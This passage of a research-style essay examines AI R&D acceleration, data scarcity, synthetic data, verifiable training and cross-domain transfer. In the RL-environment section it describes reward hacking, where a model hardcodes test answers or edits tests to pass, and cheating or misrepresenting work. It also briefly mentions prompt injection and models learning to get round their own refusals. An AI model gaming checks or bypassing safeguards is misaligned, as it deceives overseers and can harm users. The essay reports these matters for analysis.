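METR ruled out only faster *growth* in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Growth at the old rate could still be responsible for much of the company's progress, and the finding doesn't cover the computing used for experiments. In a reply from 28 November, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more computing when they get more done. He calculates that if Anthropic did this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

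Anthropic had computing to spare for research. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that it spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving paying users. The rest covers training, research and free users, among other things, so we can't tell how much went to experiments.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. But the reported and measured gains would probably differ even if the answers were accurate, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for a chip to run it.

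The estimated acceleration also depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR's team had some disagreements, and that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define and grade.

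A larger model is another possible explanation. Before METR's study, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much as its predecessor and was probably about five times as large. Gains from such a jump in size wouldn't continue at the same rate. thezvi acknowledges that the record of released models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos and no other change. The unreleased models and METR's finding on training compute make this less likely.

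Outsiders can't check that finding, however. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers move faster. Even the people who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it. One reason to trust METR's judgement is that, according to thezvi, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration.

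### Replies from the sceptics

Two well-known objections came out before METR's study. The earlier one was *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published on 27 September. Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and technology forecaster, argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. He also argued that ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources and perhaps better AI as well.

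METR's results weaken the first of these points, at least for benchmark scores at one company, but they weaken the second less. Naam calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. A laboratory could double its speed with AI's help and then slow down again as the remaining problems got harder. Naam adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

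Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts most of the acceleration but doesn't expect it to lead to general superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, published on 9 October, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large computing clusters within a few years. He also thinks AI could automate research on pretraining, including choosing the network design and data, in two to three years. Much of this work is easy to score, for example by how many tokens each chip processes per second. But he doesn't expect automating it to make models "dramatically different in nature", and he thinks they may never gain economically valuable superhuman skills outside mathematics and programming.

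METR's study fits Lambert's view fairly well, because the acceleration it found was on well-specified tasks and came mainly from AI assisting human researchers. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Forethought's argument requires a much better learning algorithm, and faster engineering might not produce one, although it would let researchers test far more ideas. Lambert also expects developers to use up the easiest efficiency gains within a few years, in which case the pace of progress in 2026 would be a poor basis for predicting the pace in 2030.

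Stanford's AI100 project published its new report on 10 November, five days after METR's. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel found scaling was running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the leading models cost too much. This seems to contradict METR, which saw no significant bottleneck in either. The findings may differ partly because METR looked one year ahead at a single very well-funded company, while the panel assessed the whole field.

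The panel's position is also milder than that headline suggests. It expects the next phase of AI to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) likewise lists among its takeaways a shift towards using more computing when a model answers. These are ways round a shortage, which is roughly what Forethought predicts. The panel says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

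Developers may also slow down before any shortage forces them to. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed slowing development of the most advanced models on safety grounds. Világgazdaság reported in December that Anthropic had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January.

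## Can machine-made data replace human data?

If developers can make training data with computing, they can make up for a shortage of data by using more computing. They can train on the same text more than once, have a model rewrite or generate text, keep generated answers that pass an automatic check, or build RL environments. Repeating and rewriting text increases the effective supply of data by a factor that experiments can estimate. Checked answers and RL environments have no obvious upper limit, but they only work where a program can check whether the work is good.

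### Training on the same text again

Researchers call one pass through a dataset an epoch. To find out how much later epochs add, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that went through 178 billion tokens once. The team fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

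$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and $R^*$ is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs ($R = 3$) are then worth 3.7 times the original text, and 16 epochs are worth 10.5 times. No amount of repetition makes the text worth more than 16 times the original.

By this formula, seven passes through the cleaned web text in Dolma 3, a total of 57 trillion tokens, are equivalent to 48 trillion fresh tokens. More passes could raise this to at most 130 trillion, which would still cover less than two years of growth at the present rate.

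Later experiments suggest that the formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition. In the formula, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful, whereas real models eventually overfit, meaning they memorise the training text and get worse at predicting anything else. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that each further epoch does more damage than the one before. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that about a quarter of repeated runs produced worse results than a single pass over the same text.

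Their main experiment used models with 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of a repeated token then fell, reaching half that of a fresh one after about five epochs in runs with 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten in runs with 300. Compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, repetition raised the loss by an amount roughly proportional to $RN/U$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Repeating the same text therefore raises the loss roughly ten times as much for a model ten times as large. In separate runs on 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Leading developers would face the same problem if their models kept growing after the supply of text had stopped growing.

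Overfitting has remedies, though they take a lot of computing. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular passages. Ensembling trains several models separately and averages their predictions, so that some of their mistakes cancel out. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tried both on 200 million tokens of web text. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With this, one model with 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the usual recipe would with 2.09 times as much text. Five such models together did as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much. The team extrapolated that infinitely many models of infinite size would raise this to 5.17 times.

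Training the five models takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP) if each makes 16 passes through the text. Training one model on a single pass through the same text, with 20 tokens per parameter, would take about a ten-thousandth of that. For a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, using ten thousand times the compute of such a single pass would require more than 10³⁰ FLOP, several times the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. The largest developers could still run weaker versions of the method. They could also reduce running costs by training one small model on the ensemble's output, which preserved 83% of the advantage of an eight-model ensemble.

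A developer that is short of one kind of text, as the Olmo team was with mathematics, could use these methods on that text alone. Kim and colleagues trained eight copies of an existing model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one copy trained in the standard way on all 73 billion tokens. However, the comparison is tilted in favour of the eight copies, because smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and Kim and colleagues didn't use them in the longer run.

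Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a further gain from also training the model on copies of the text with random words hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. They also found that the gap between models trained on less and more unique text widened as models grew. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, that gap is the same for every model size, so the law probably understates how much a shortage of text hurts a large model.

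All these experiments are tiny by the standards of leading developers. K2-Horizon's corpus is about 100,000 times the size of a 200-million-token dataset. However, the gains in the 2025 study persisted up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is some reason to expect them at larger scales.

### Text written by models

Rewriting gives a model the same content in different words. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford team had the model Llama 3.1 8B write up to 32 encyclopedia-style versions of each of 164,000 web documents. They then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mix of the originals and the rewrites. It predicted ordinary web text as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text and no rewrites, and more rewrites would probably have added little. This figure rose to 1.64 when the team joined all the versions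 of a document into one long text, and to 1.80 when they instead inserted generated explanations between the parts of the original.

The rewrites were an inefficient substitute for real text, with nearly 40 synthetic tokens replacing each real one. They averaged 708 tokens each and totalled 3.7 billion tokens, but replaced only about 96 million tokens of real text. The rewriting model had also been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the gain may come from that training. The team has evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, but a developer of the most capable models has no stronger model to use for the rewriting. The result would be more relevant to developers who are running out of text if the rewriting model had been trained only on the same 200 million tokens.

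A model that learns from other models' text may also inherit and compound their mistakes. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called this process model collapse. Rare information is lost first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, a successor trained from scratch on only those sentences cannot learn about it, and neither can any later model in the chain. Real models also learn imperfectly, which adds errors in every generation.

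Shumailov and colleagues tested what happens when language models train on text written by earlier models. They started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. Each model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block in its dataset, and the next model trained on those continuations. The team measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Later generations lost part of that gain, and their text drifted off topic. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the second model wrote about a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and a model several generations later wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

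Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that synthetic text replaces real text. On the internet, new text is mostly added to what is already there. The team trained a series of small models on short children's stories, and each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error rose with every generation. When the team added them to the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. To check whether this was only because the dataset was larger, they ran a control in which it grew at the same rate but contained only synthetic stories. Performance still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement, so keeping the original stories helped beyond making the dataset larger.

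A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Suppose each model estimates a single quantity by averaging over its training data, and each new batch adds a random error $e$ of typical size 1. If batch $n$ replaces everything, the whole error goes into the new estimate. If it joins $n-1$ earlier batches of equal size, it makes up only $1/n$ of the data:

$$w_n = w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

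Here $w_n$ is the estimate after $n$ generations. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up to $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$, which never exceeds 1.65. In the control, where a growing synthetic dataset replaces the old one, the sum is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows slowly but without limit.

| Generations | New data replaces old | Growing synthetic data replaces old | New data joins old |
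|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The experimental results are more mixed than the table suggests. With an image model, error still rose when the team added data, but much more slowly, and rare details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" children's stories, so that experiment shows the value of keeping the original dataset, whether or not humans wrote it.

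Some researchers are more worried. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a mathematical proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's improvement, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that a small share can cause collapse. These findings don't necessarily contradict the result for added data, because error that stays below a fixed limit may also stop falling. A developer hoping to replace the next hundred trillion tokens of human text needs the error to keep falling.

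Tests of different mixtures suggest that a substantial share of synthetic text can help. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) compared five amounts of synthetic text, from zero to 100 billion tokens, in training runs on the scale of 200 billion tokens. Prediction of ordinary text kept improving as the amount rose, but most question-answering scores peaked at around 75 billion. Synthetic text can help even when the model that generates it is no larger than the one being trained. Kim and colleagues (2025) had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text plus the original 200 million tokens. The new model was clearly better than the first.

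The choice of synthetic text matters as well as the amount. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that relying on only a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports stable improvement over repeated rounds of training on reasoning problems when a selection method chose the new examples.

### Answers that a program can check

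When a model rewrites a text, the result can't contain a fact that was in neither the text nor the model. An automatic checker, however, adds information from outside the model by identifying which of the model's attempts are correct. This is most useful for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

Integration in calculus is a good example. Differentiating a function only requires following fixed rules, but working back from a derivative to the function often takes some insight. A program can pick a random function, such as $x^2 \ln x$, differentiate it to get $2x \ln x + x$, and ask the model which function has this derivative. The model writes 64 solutions with full working, and the program differentiates each final answer and compares the result with the question. It discards the solutions that fail and adds the rest to the training data. The program can keep inventing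 functions, so the supply is endless.

The model doesn't have to be good at the task already. If 5% of its attempts succeed, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 64 does, and each problem yields an average of 3.2 correct solutions. A million problems would yield about 3.2 million. With a 32-billion-parameter model and 2,000 tokens per attempt, making all the attempts takes about 8 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1% of the computation used to pretrain Olmo. As the model improves, the program can move on to harder functions.

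The method stops working when problems are far too hard for the model. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 64 attempts solve 0.6% of the problems. Harder problems also require a more accurate checker. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 5% of the time, 16% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right only 0.1% of the time, 91% are wrong. Checking by differentiation hardly ever lets a wrong answer through, but a handful of tests might easily pass a faulty computer program.

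A correct final answer can also come from faulty reasoning. Mathematicians can avoid this with Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of machine-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them formalised in Lean. But Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting, or whether its formal statement matches what the writer meant.

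Ding and Wang (2026) conclude in *Grounded Scaling* that the world is running out of "external arbitration that text is true", not of text. They suggest getting it from commercial platforms, where an AI system can find out whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms, but their diagnosis fits the experiments on model collapse well. Unchecked machine-made text helps only when combined with an anchor such as the original data, while for checked answers the check itself serves as the anchor.

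### Building an RL environment

Many tasks are too long for a single question and answer, so developers build RL environments for them, each with a task, tools and a scorer. According to Forethought, some companies make these environments out of real software. A builder might start with a program that converts documents between file formats, delete the code for one format, and ask the model to write it again. The tools would be a text editor and a command line. The scorer would run the tests that the original program passed and report the share that the new code passes. After every attempt, the environment returns to its starting state, so thousands of attempts can run side by side.

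Live websites make poor environments because they change from one visit to the next. Ding and Wang give the example of a six-step purchase, from finding suppliers to confirming delivery. If the website responds correctly 90% of the time at each step, even a model that makes no mistakes completes the purchase on the first try only 53% of the time. The model gets a low score for good work nearly half the time, so builders usually prefer a stable imitation of a website to the real one.

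The cost of an environment consists mostly of expert time and computing. Suppose an expert spends 20 hours on one environment at $150 an hour, which comes to $3,000. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token then makes 1,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, which takes about 10¹⁹ operations. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. At a tenth of the H100 speed assumed earlier, the attempts take about 70 chip-hours and cost $140, so the expert accounts for nearly the whole cost. If each attempt were 100 times as long, however, the computing would cost about $14,000. As tasks get longer, the main constraint may therefore shift from expert time to chips.

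The expert spends much of their time on the scorer, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the score. In the file-conversion example, the model could get full marks by writing a working converter, by writing a program that recognises the test files and returns stored answers, or, if it has access to the tests, by changing them so that everything passes. The builder can hide the tests, lock the scorer and generate new files for each attempt, but has to anticipate the cheats. Chan and colleagues list cheating on tasks and misrepresenting work among the weaknesses of current AI systems. Ding and Wang argue that an imperfect scorer limits how much a model can gain from this kind of training.

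Some of the environments from Trajectory Labs, Peter McIntyre's company, train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Designing these tasks takes experienced red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. McIntyre told Transformer that the supply of top red-teamers is limited, and that a builder who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". Models could do part of this work by writing tasks and tests, but an expert still has to make sure that a high score means good work.

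Recording experts at their jobs takes little of their time, but a recording has no scorer, and turning it into an environment takes most of the work of building one from scratch. For example, if a camera follows an accountant who is closing a company's books for the month, someone still has to state the task, recreate the company's files as they were that morning, and decide which results would be acceptable.

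A developer could skip the scorer and train a model to imitate the accountant. But the recording mostly contains situations that a competent accountant gets into, so a model that makes an early mistake may soon face one that the recording doesn't cover. McIntyre thinks that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods, but that this could change.

### Where automatic checks run out

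Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming quickly and cheaply. Chan and colleagues think that advances in biology and some other fields might depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. The integration example involves 64 million attempts. If a program took one second to check each attempt, 1,000 processors would finish in about 18 hours. If each check were a laboratory experiment that cost only $100, the total would be $6.4 billion. A biologist could learn from far fewer experiments, but present training methods need many attempts.

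Some work has no agreed check. Two good lawyers may disagree about whether a contract protects their client, and the answer may only emerge in a dispute years later. AI research includes both work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. A researcher can often measure within hours whether a change makes training faster, but it may take months to find out whether a line of research was worth starting. So computing can replace human data quite well for the measurable parts of AI research, but much less well for research judgement, unless skill at the measurable parts carries over to judgement.

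This boundary would move if AI systems could reliably grade work that no program can check. To test this, a developer could train a model to draft contracts using only another model's grades. At several points during training, experienced lawyers would rate its drafts without knowing which version had written them. If their ratings kept rising with the grades, computing could replace expert judgement in at least one field that has no automatic check. If the grades rose while the lawyers' ratings stayed flat, the model would only have learned how to get high grades.

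## Does poor transfer come from missing data or from the learning algorithm?

Training in fields where answers can be checked automatically would be much more useful if the skills carried over to fields where they can't. Current models transfer skills unevenly, and researchers have two main explanations. One is that the training data leaves out too many kinds of task. The other is that the learning algorithm may pick up tricks specific to each kind of task, however many kinds it is trained on.

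### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model has learned ten office programs and completes 30% of tasks in an unfamiliar one. Its developers then train it on 90 more programs, but not on the test program. If the problem was that the training data covered too few programs, the test score should rise a lot, perhaps to 70%. If the problem was the learning algorithm, the model should get better at the 90 new programs but stay near 30% on the test. In that case, a better algorithm should raise the test score even with only the original ten programs as training data.

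Both explanations can be partly right. If a model can handle any new program after learning 100 of them, broader training data has helped, but the model is still a much worse learner than an office worker who needs to learn only three. The number of training domains a model needs therefore matters as much as whether extra domains help.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Many of these experiments train on mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model that had only been through pretraining, and trained copies of it on mathematical problems alone. One copy used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Another used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. The solutions came from a larger model, and the team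 kept only those with correct answers. These were some of the scores:

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
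| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising made-up answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score in the table, although the model practised only mathematics. Both copies trained on the same problems, so the difference between them supports the algorithm explanation. However, part of that difference is forgetting, and a method that does less damage to old skills isn't necessarily better at producing new ones. Reinforcement learning barely changed the score for following instructions, while fine-tuning cut it by 27 points. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's choice of words much further from the original's.

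In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied transfer among six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (mostly working out what a program does without running it). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested each model on all six. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on another domain, but improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when trained on that same domain.

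Cheng and colleagues suggest that the second group of results has more to do with coverage, although it looks like the local gain that the algorithm explanation predicts. The pretraining data already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out those skills. The data included far less from the other three domains, so the models had to learn them.

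The team then trained on about 92,000 problems from all six domains and compared the results with those of other models built on the same Qwen2.5 base, most of them trained on mathematics alone. On Zebra puzzles, which give clues about who lives in which house, the broadly trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4%, while the three comparison models scored 1.0% or less. It averaged 43.3 over 17 tests, compared with 35.4 for the best comparison model.

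Fifteen of those tests came from the domains in its training, however, so the average mostly shows that practice helps. The coverage explanation makes its distinctive prediction about the other two:

| Model | IFEval | LiveBench (a mixed test) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, six domains | 35.8 | 18.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, three narrower rivals | 32.7 to 39.6 | 12.6 to 19.8 |
| 32 billion parameters, six domains | 55.5 | 34.3 |
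| 32 billion parameters, two narrower rivals | 38.3 and 55.3 | 28.3 and 28.8 |

The smaller six-domain model led on neither test, and the larger one had a clear lead only on LiveBench. The models they were compared with differed in training recipe as well as in domains, so these results are weak evidence for or against broad domain coverage, but they favour it much less than the overall average does.

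### Changing the method and keeping the problems

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025; SFT is supervised fine-tuning) trained Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a task under one rule and tested it under another. One task was a card game in which the player must make 24 from four cards. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. With the cards 2, 3, 4 and king, for example, the training rule allows 3 × 4 + 10 + 2 = 24. Under the test rule, the same calculation gives 27, so the player needs a different one, such as 13 + 3 + 4 × 2.

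The other task was finding a route through city streets. The model learned to give compass directions, and the test required it to say "left" or "right". Each task had a version in text and a version with images. Under the new rules, the models scored:

| Task | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
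| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Poor navigation alone probably doesn't explain the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%. The navigation scores count single steps rather than whole routes, and a model that navigated badly would still sometimes turn the right way by luck. The model may well have kept using the compass words from its training. This weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence for the algorithm explanation. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the failure of fine-tuning to a small gap in the training data. The examples all carry the same instructions, so the model can succeed without using them. With varied instructions and step-by-step solutions, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on that paper's tests.

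Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another uneven comparison, in which reinforcement learning usually makes several attempts at each problem while fine-tuning often gets one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per problem, raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, did almost as well. Adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers closed the remaining gap, perhaps because many of their steps were still sound.

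A language model then identified 138 methods in these solutions. Larger datasets contained more examples of the rare methods, and the models trained on them used those methods more often on the other tests. This supports the coverage explanation, but only for methods within mathematics, not for new domains. Hou and colleagues also proved, for a very simplified transformer, that reinforcement learning learns every correct method about equally, while fine-tuning learns only those that are common enough in its data. If real models behave the same way, the choice of algorithm matters most when coverage is poor.

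However, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning only after reinforcement learning had trained the model that supplied 90% of the solutions in the best fine-tuning dataset.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, improved transfer by training for longer on the same data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematical solutions. After one pass, the model had improved at mathematics but not much elsewhere, and it had become worse at following instructions, as in the 2025 experiment by Huan and colleagues. The team then made eight passes through the data. Scores in other domains often fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. The instruction-following score ended at 68.9%, up from 64.2% before training.

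The content of the solutions also mattered. All the rows below the first describe eight passes through datasets of about the same size:

| Training data | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics, with the full reasoning | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same solutions, without the exploratory reasoning | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| The same problems, with short solutions written by people | 20.4% | 38.4% |
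| Countdown, with the full reasoning | 43.8% | 53.0% |

Countdown is a number game like making 24 from four cards. It contains no science, but training a model on it raised the model's science score by 9 points, probably because the game's solutions show how to try something, notice that it has failed, and go back. A narrow dataset can therefore transfer widely, which is hard to explain if every new domain needs its own examples.

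Ren and colleagues also compared repetition with variety. With the same batch size and number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples produced a score of 59.9% on the science test, while one pass through 20,000 produced 46.8%. The number of passes counts here as part of the learning algorithm, so this supports a mild version of the algorithm explanation, in which the standard method works but earlier studies may have stopped it too soon. However, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse, possibly because it copied the length of the solutions without learning the procedure. The larger models also became more willing to answer harmful requests. The team suspects they had learned to keep looking for a way round obstacles, including their own refusals.

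The yearly BabyLM challenge limits data more strictly. Entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear growing up, or 10 million in a harder category. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, changed how the network's layers pass information to each other. According to the organisers' *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt and colleagues, 2023), the best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried ordering the text from easy to hard, but this mostly failed. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones.

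A better algorithm can learn more from the same text. But the competition mainly tests grammar and language understanding, so it is better evidence about sample efficiency than about transfer to unfamiliar domains. The organisers found in 2024 that entries with more training compute tended to score higher, so not all of the gain came from better ideas.

### Adding more training domains

The most direct test of coverage is to add training domains and measure performance on others. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 small RL environments, including sorting, Sudoku and integration, each of which can generate endless problems. They held out 50 for testing and trained models on collections of up to 256 of the others. Models trained on larger collections consistently scored better on the 50 held-out environments.

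The team also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 environments, after extensive reinforcement learning had almost stopped improving it. The new environments raised its average on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing with its old training data raised the average by 0.49 points and took more than three times as much computing. This is what the coverage explanation predicts, though 3.37 points is a modest gain from 400 hand-built environments.

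Work on agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, shows larger gains. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from zero to about 2,000. Scores rose from 4.8% to 19.9% on a database test and from 7.0% to 47.0% on web search. They rose most between 10 and 500 environments, and adding more after that helped less.

These gains could have come from more practice instead of more variety. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separated the two effects by varying one quantity at a time. Success on held-out tasks grew fastest with the number of environments, more slowly with the number of tasks in each, and slowest with repeated attempts at the same task. Adding tasks did little until there were enough environments. Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple trained 849 models on generated tasks for *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents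 via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026). They similarly found that, as the amount of data grows, a wider variety of tools and databases helps more than a larger number of tasks.

In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence trained a model to tidy kitchens and bedrooms with a two-armed robot on wheels. It trained versions on tidying data from as few as 3 places and as many as 104, then tested them in homes the robot had never entered. Performance generally improved as the number of places grew. With 104 places, the robot did about as well as a control version whose training included data from the test homes.

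This result is strong evidence that poor transfer comes from missing data, because training in enough other homes made up for having no data from the test homes. But the robot needed about 100 homes, whereas a person who has tidied three kitchens can usually tidy a fourth. The robot also depended on data from outside these homes, including web images and recordings of other robots. Versions trained without that data did much worse, even when they had trained in the test homes.

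Training on more domains doesn't always improve transfer. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a system that examines an agent's steps and estimates whether the attempt succeeded. Its score is the probability that it ranks a successful attempt above a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding attempts by a second model to the training data raised the score on an unseen model from 0.795 to 0.835. On unseen benchmarks, however, the system did no better than an untrained version, no matter how many benchmarks it had trained on. The algorithm explanation predicts this kind of local gain, but few benchmarks were available, and a much larger collection might have helped.

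Poor-quality environments can also hide the effect of having more of them. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, found at least one fault, such as a scorer that accepts bad work, in more than 60% of the environments in a public collection for training command-line agents. When they trained on fewer than 30% of the collection and penalised agents for repeating themselves, the average gain from reinforcement learning was more than twice as large as with the full collection on one test, and 30% larger on another. A developer who had only counted environments might have blamed the learning algorithm for poor results caused by faulty scorers.

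Yao and colleagues think the two explanations apply to different stages of training. On their account, pretraining and fine-tuning teach single skills, such as installing a package, which need broad coverage. Reinforcement learning then teaches general habits, such as checking the result before stopping, which carry over to new domains. In their data, an agent's habits predicted its success fairly well (0.74 on the same scale, where guessing gives 0.5), while the presence of individual skills hardly did (0.55). *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar split as the mainstream view. If this view is right, a shortage of domains matters most before reinforcement learning starts.

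The experiments with many environments or homes do not rule out the algorithm explanation, because a better learner might reach the same scores with far fewer of them. Forethought suspects that weak generalisation and weak sample efficiency are closely linked, since both show up as poor performance where data is scarce. Testing the algorithm explanation would require varying both the number of domains and the algorithm in the same experiment. If a new algorithm needed only 10 homes to match the old one's score with 100, for example, the old algorithm would account for most of the apparent data shortage.

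### Skills the model already had

A test can lie outside the domain of a model's latest training and still resemble its pretraining data. This is especially hard to check for the Qwen models used in many of these experiments, because Alibaba hasn't published their pretraining data. When a model is trained on mathematics and gets better at science, it may be learning something that applies to both. Or it may have seen thousands of similar science questions during pretraining, and only needed practice at giving long, careful answers.

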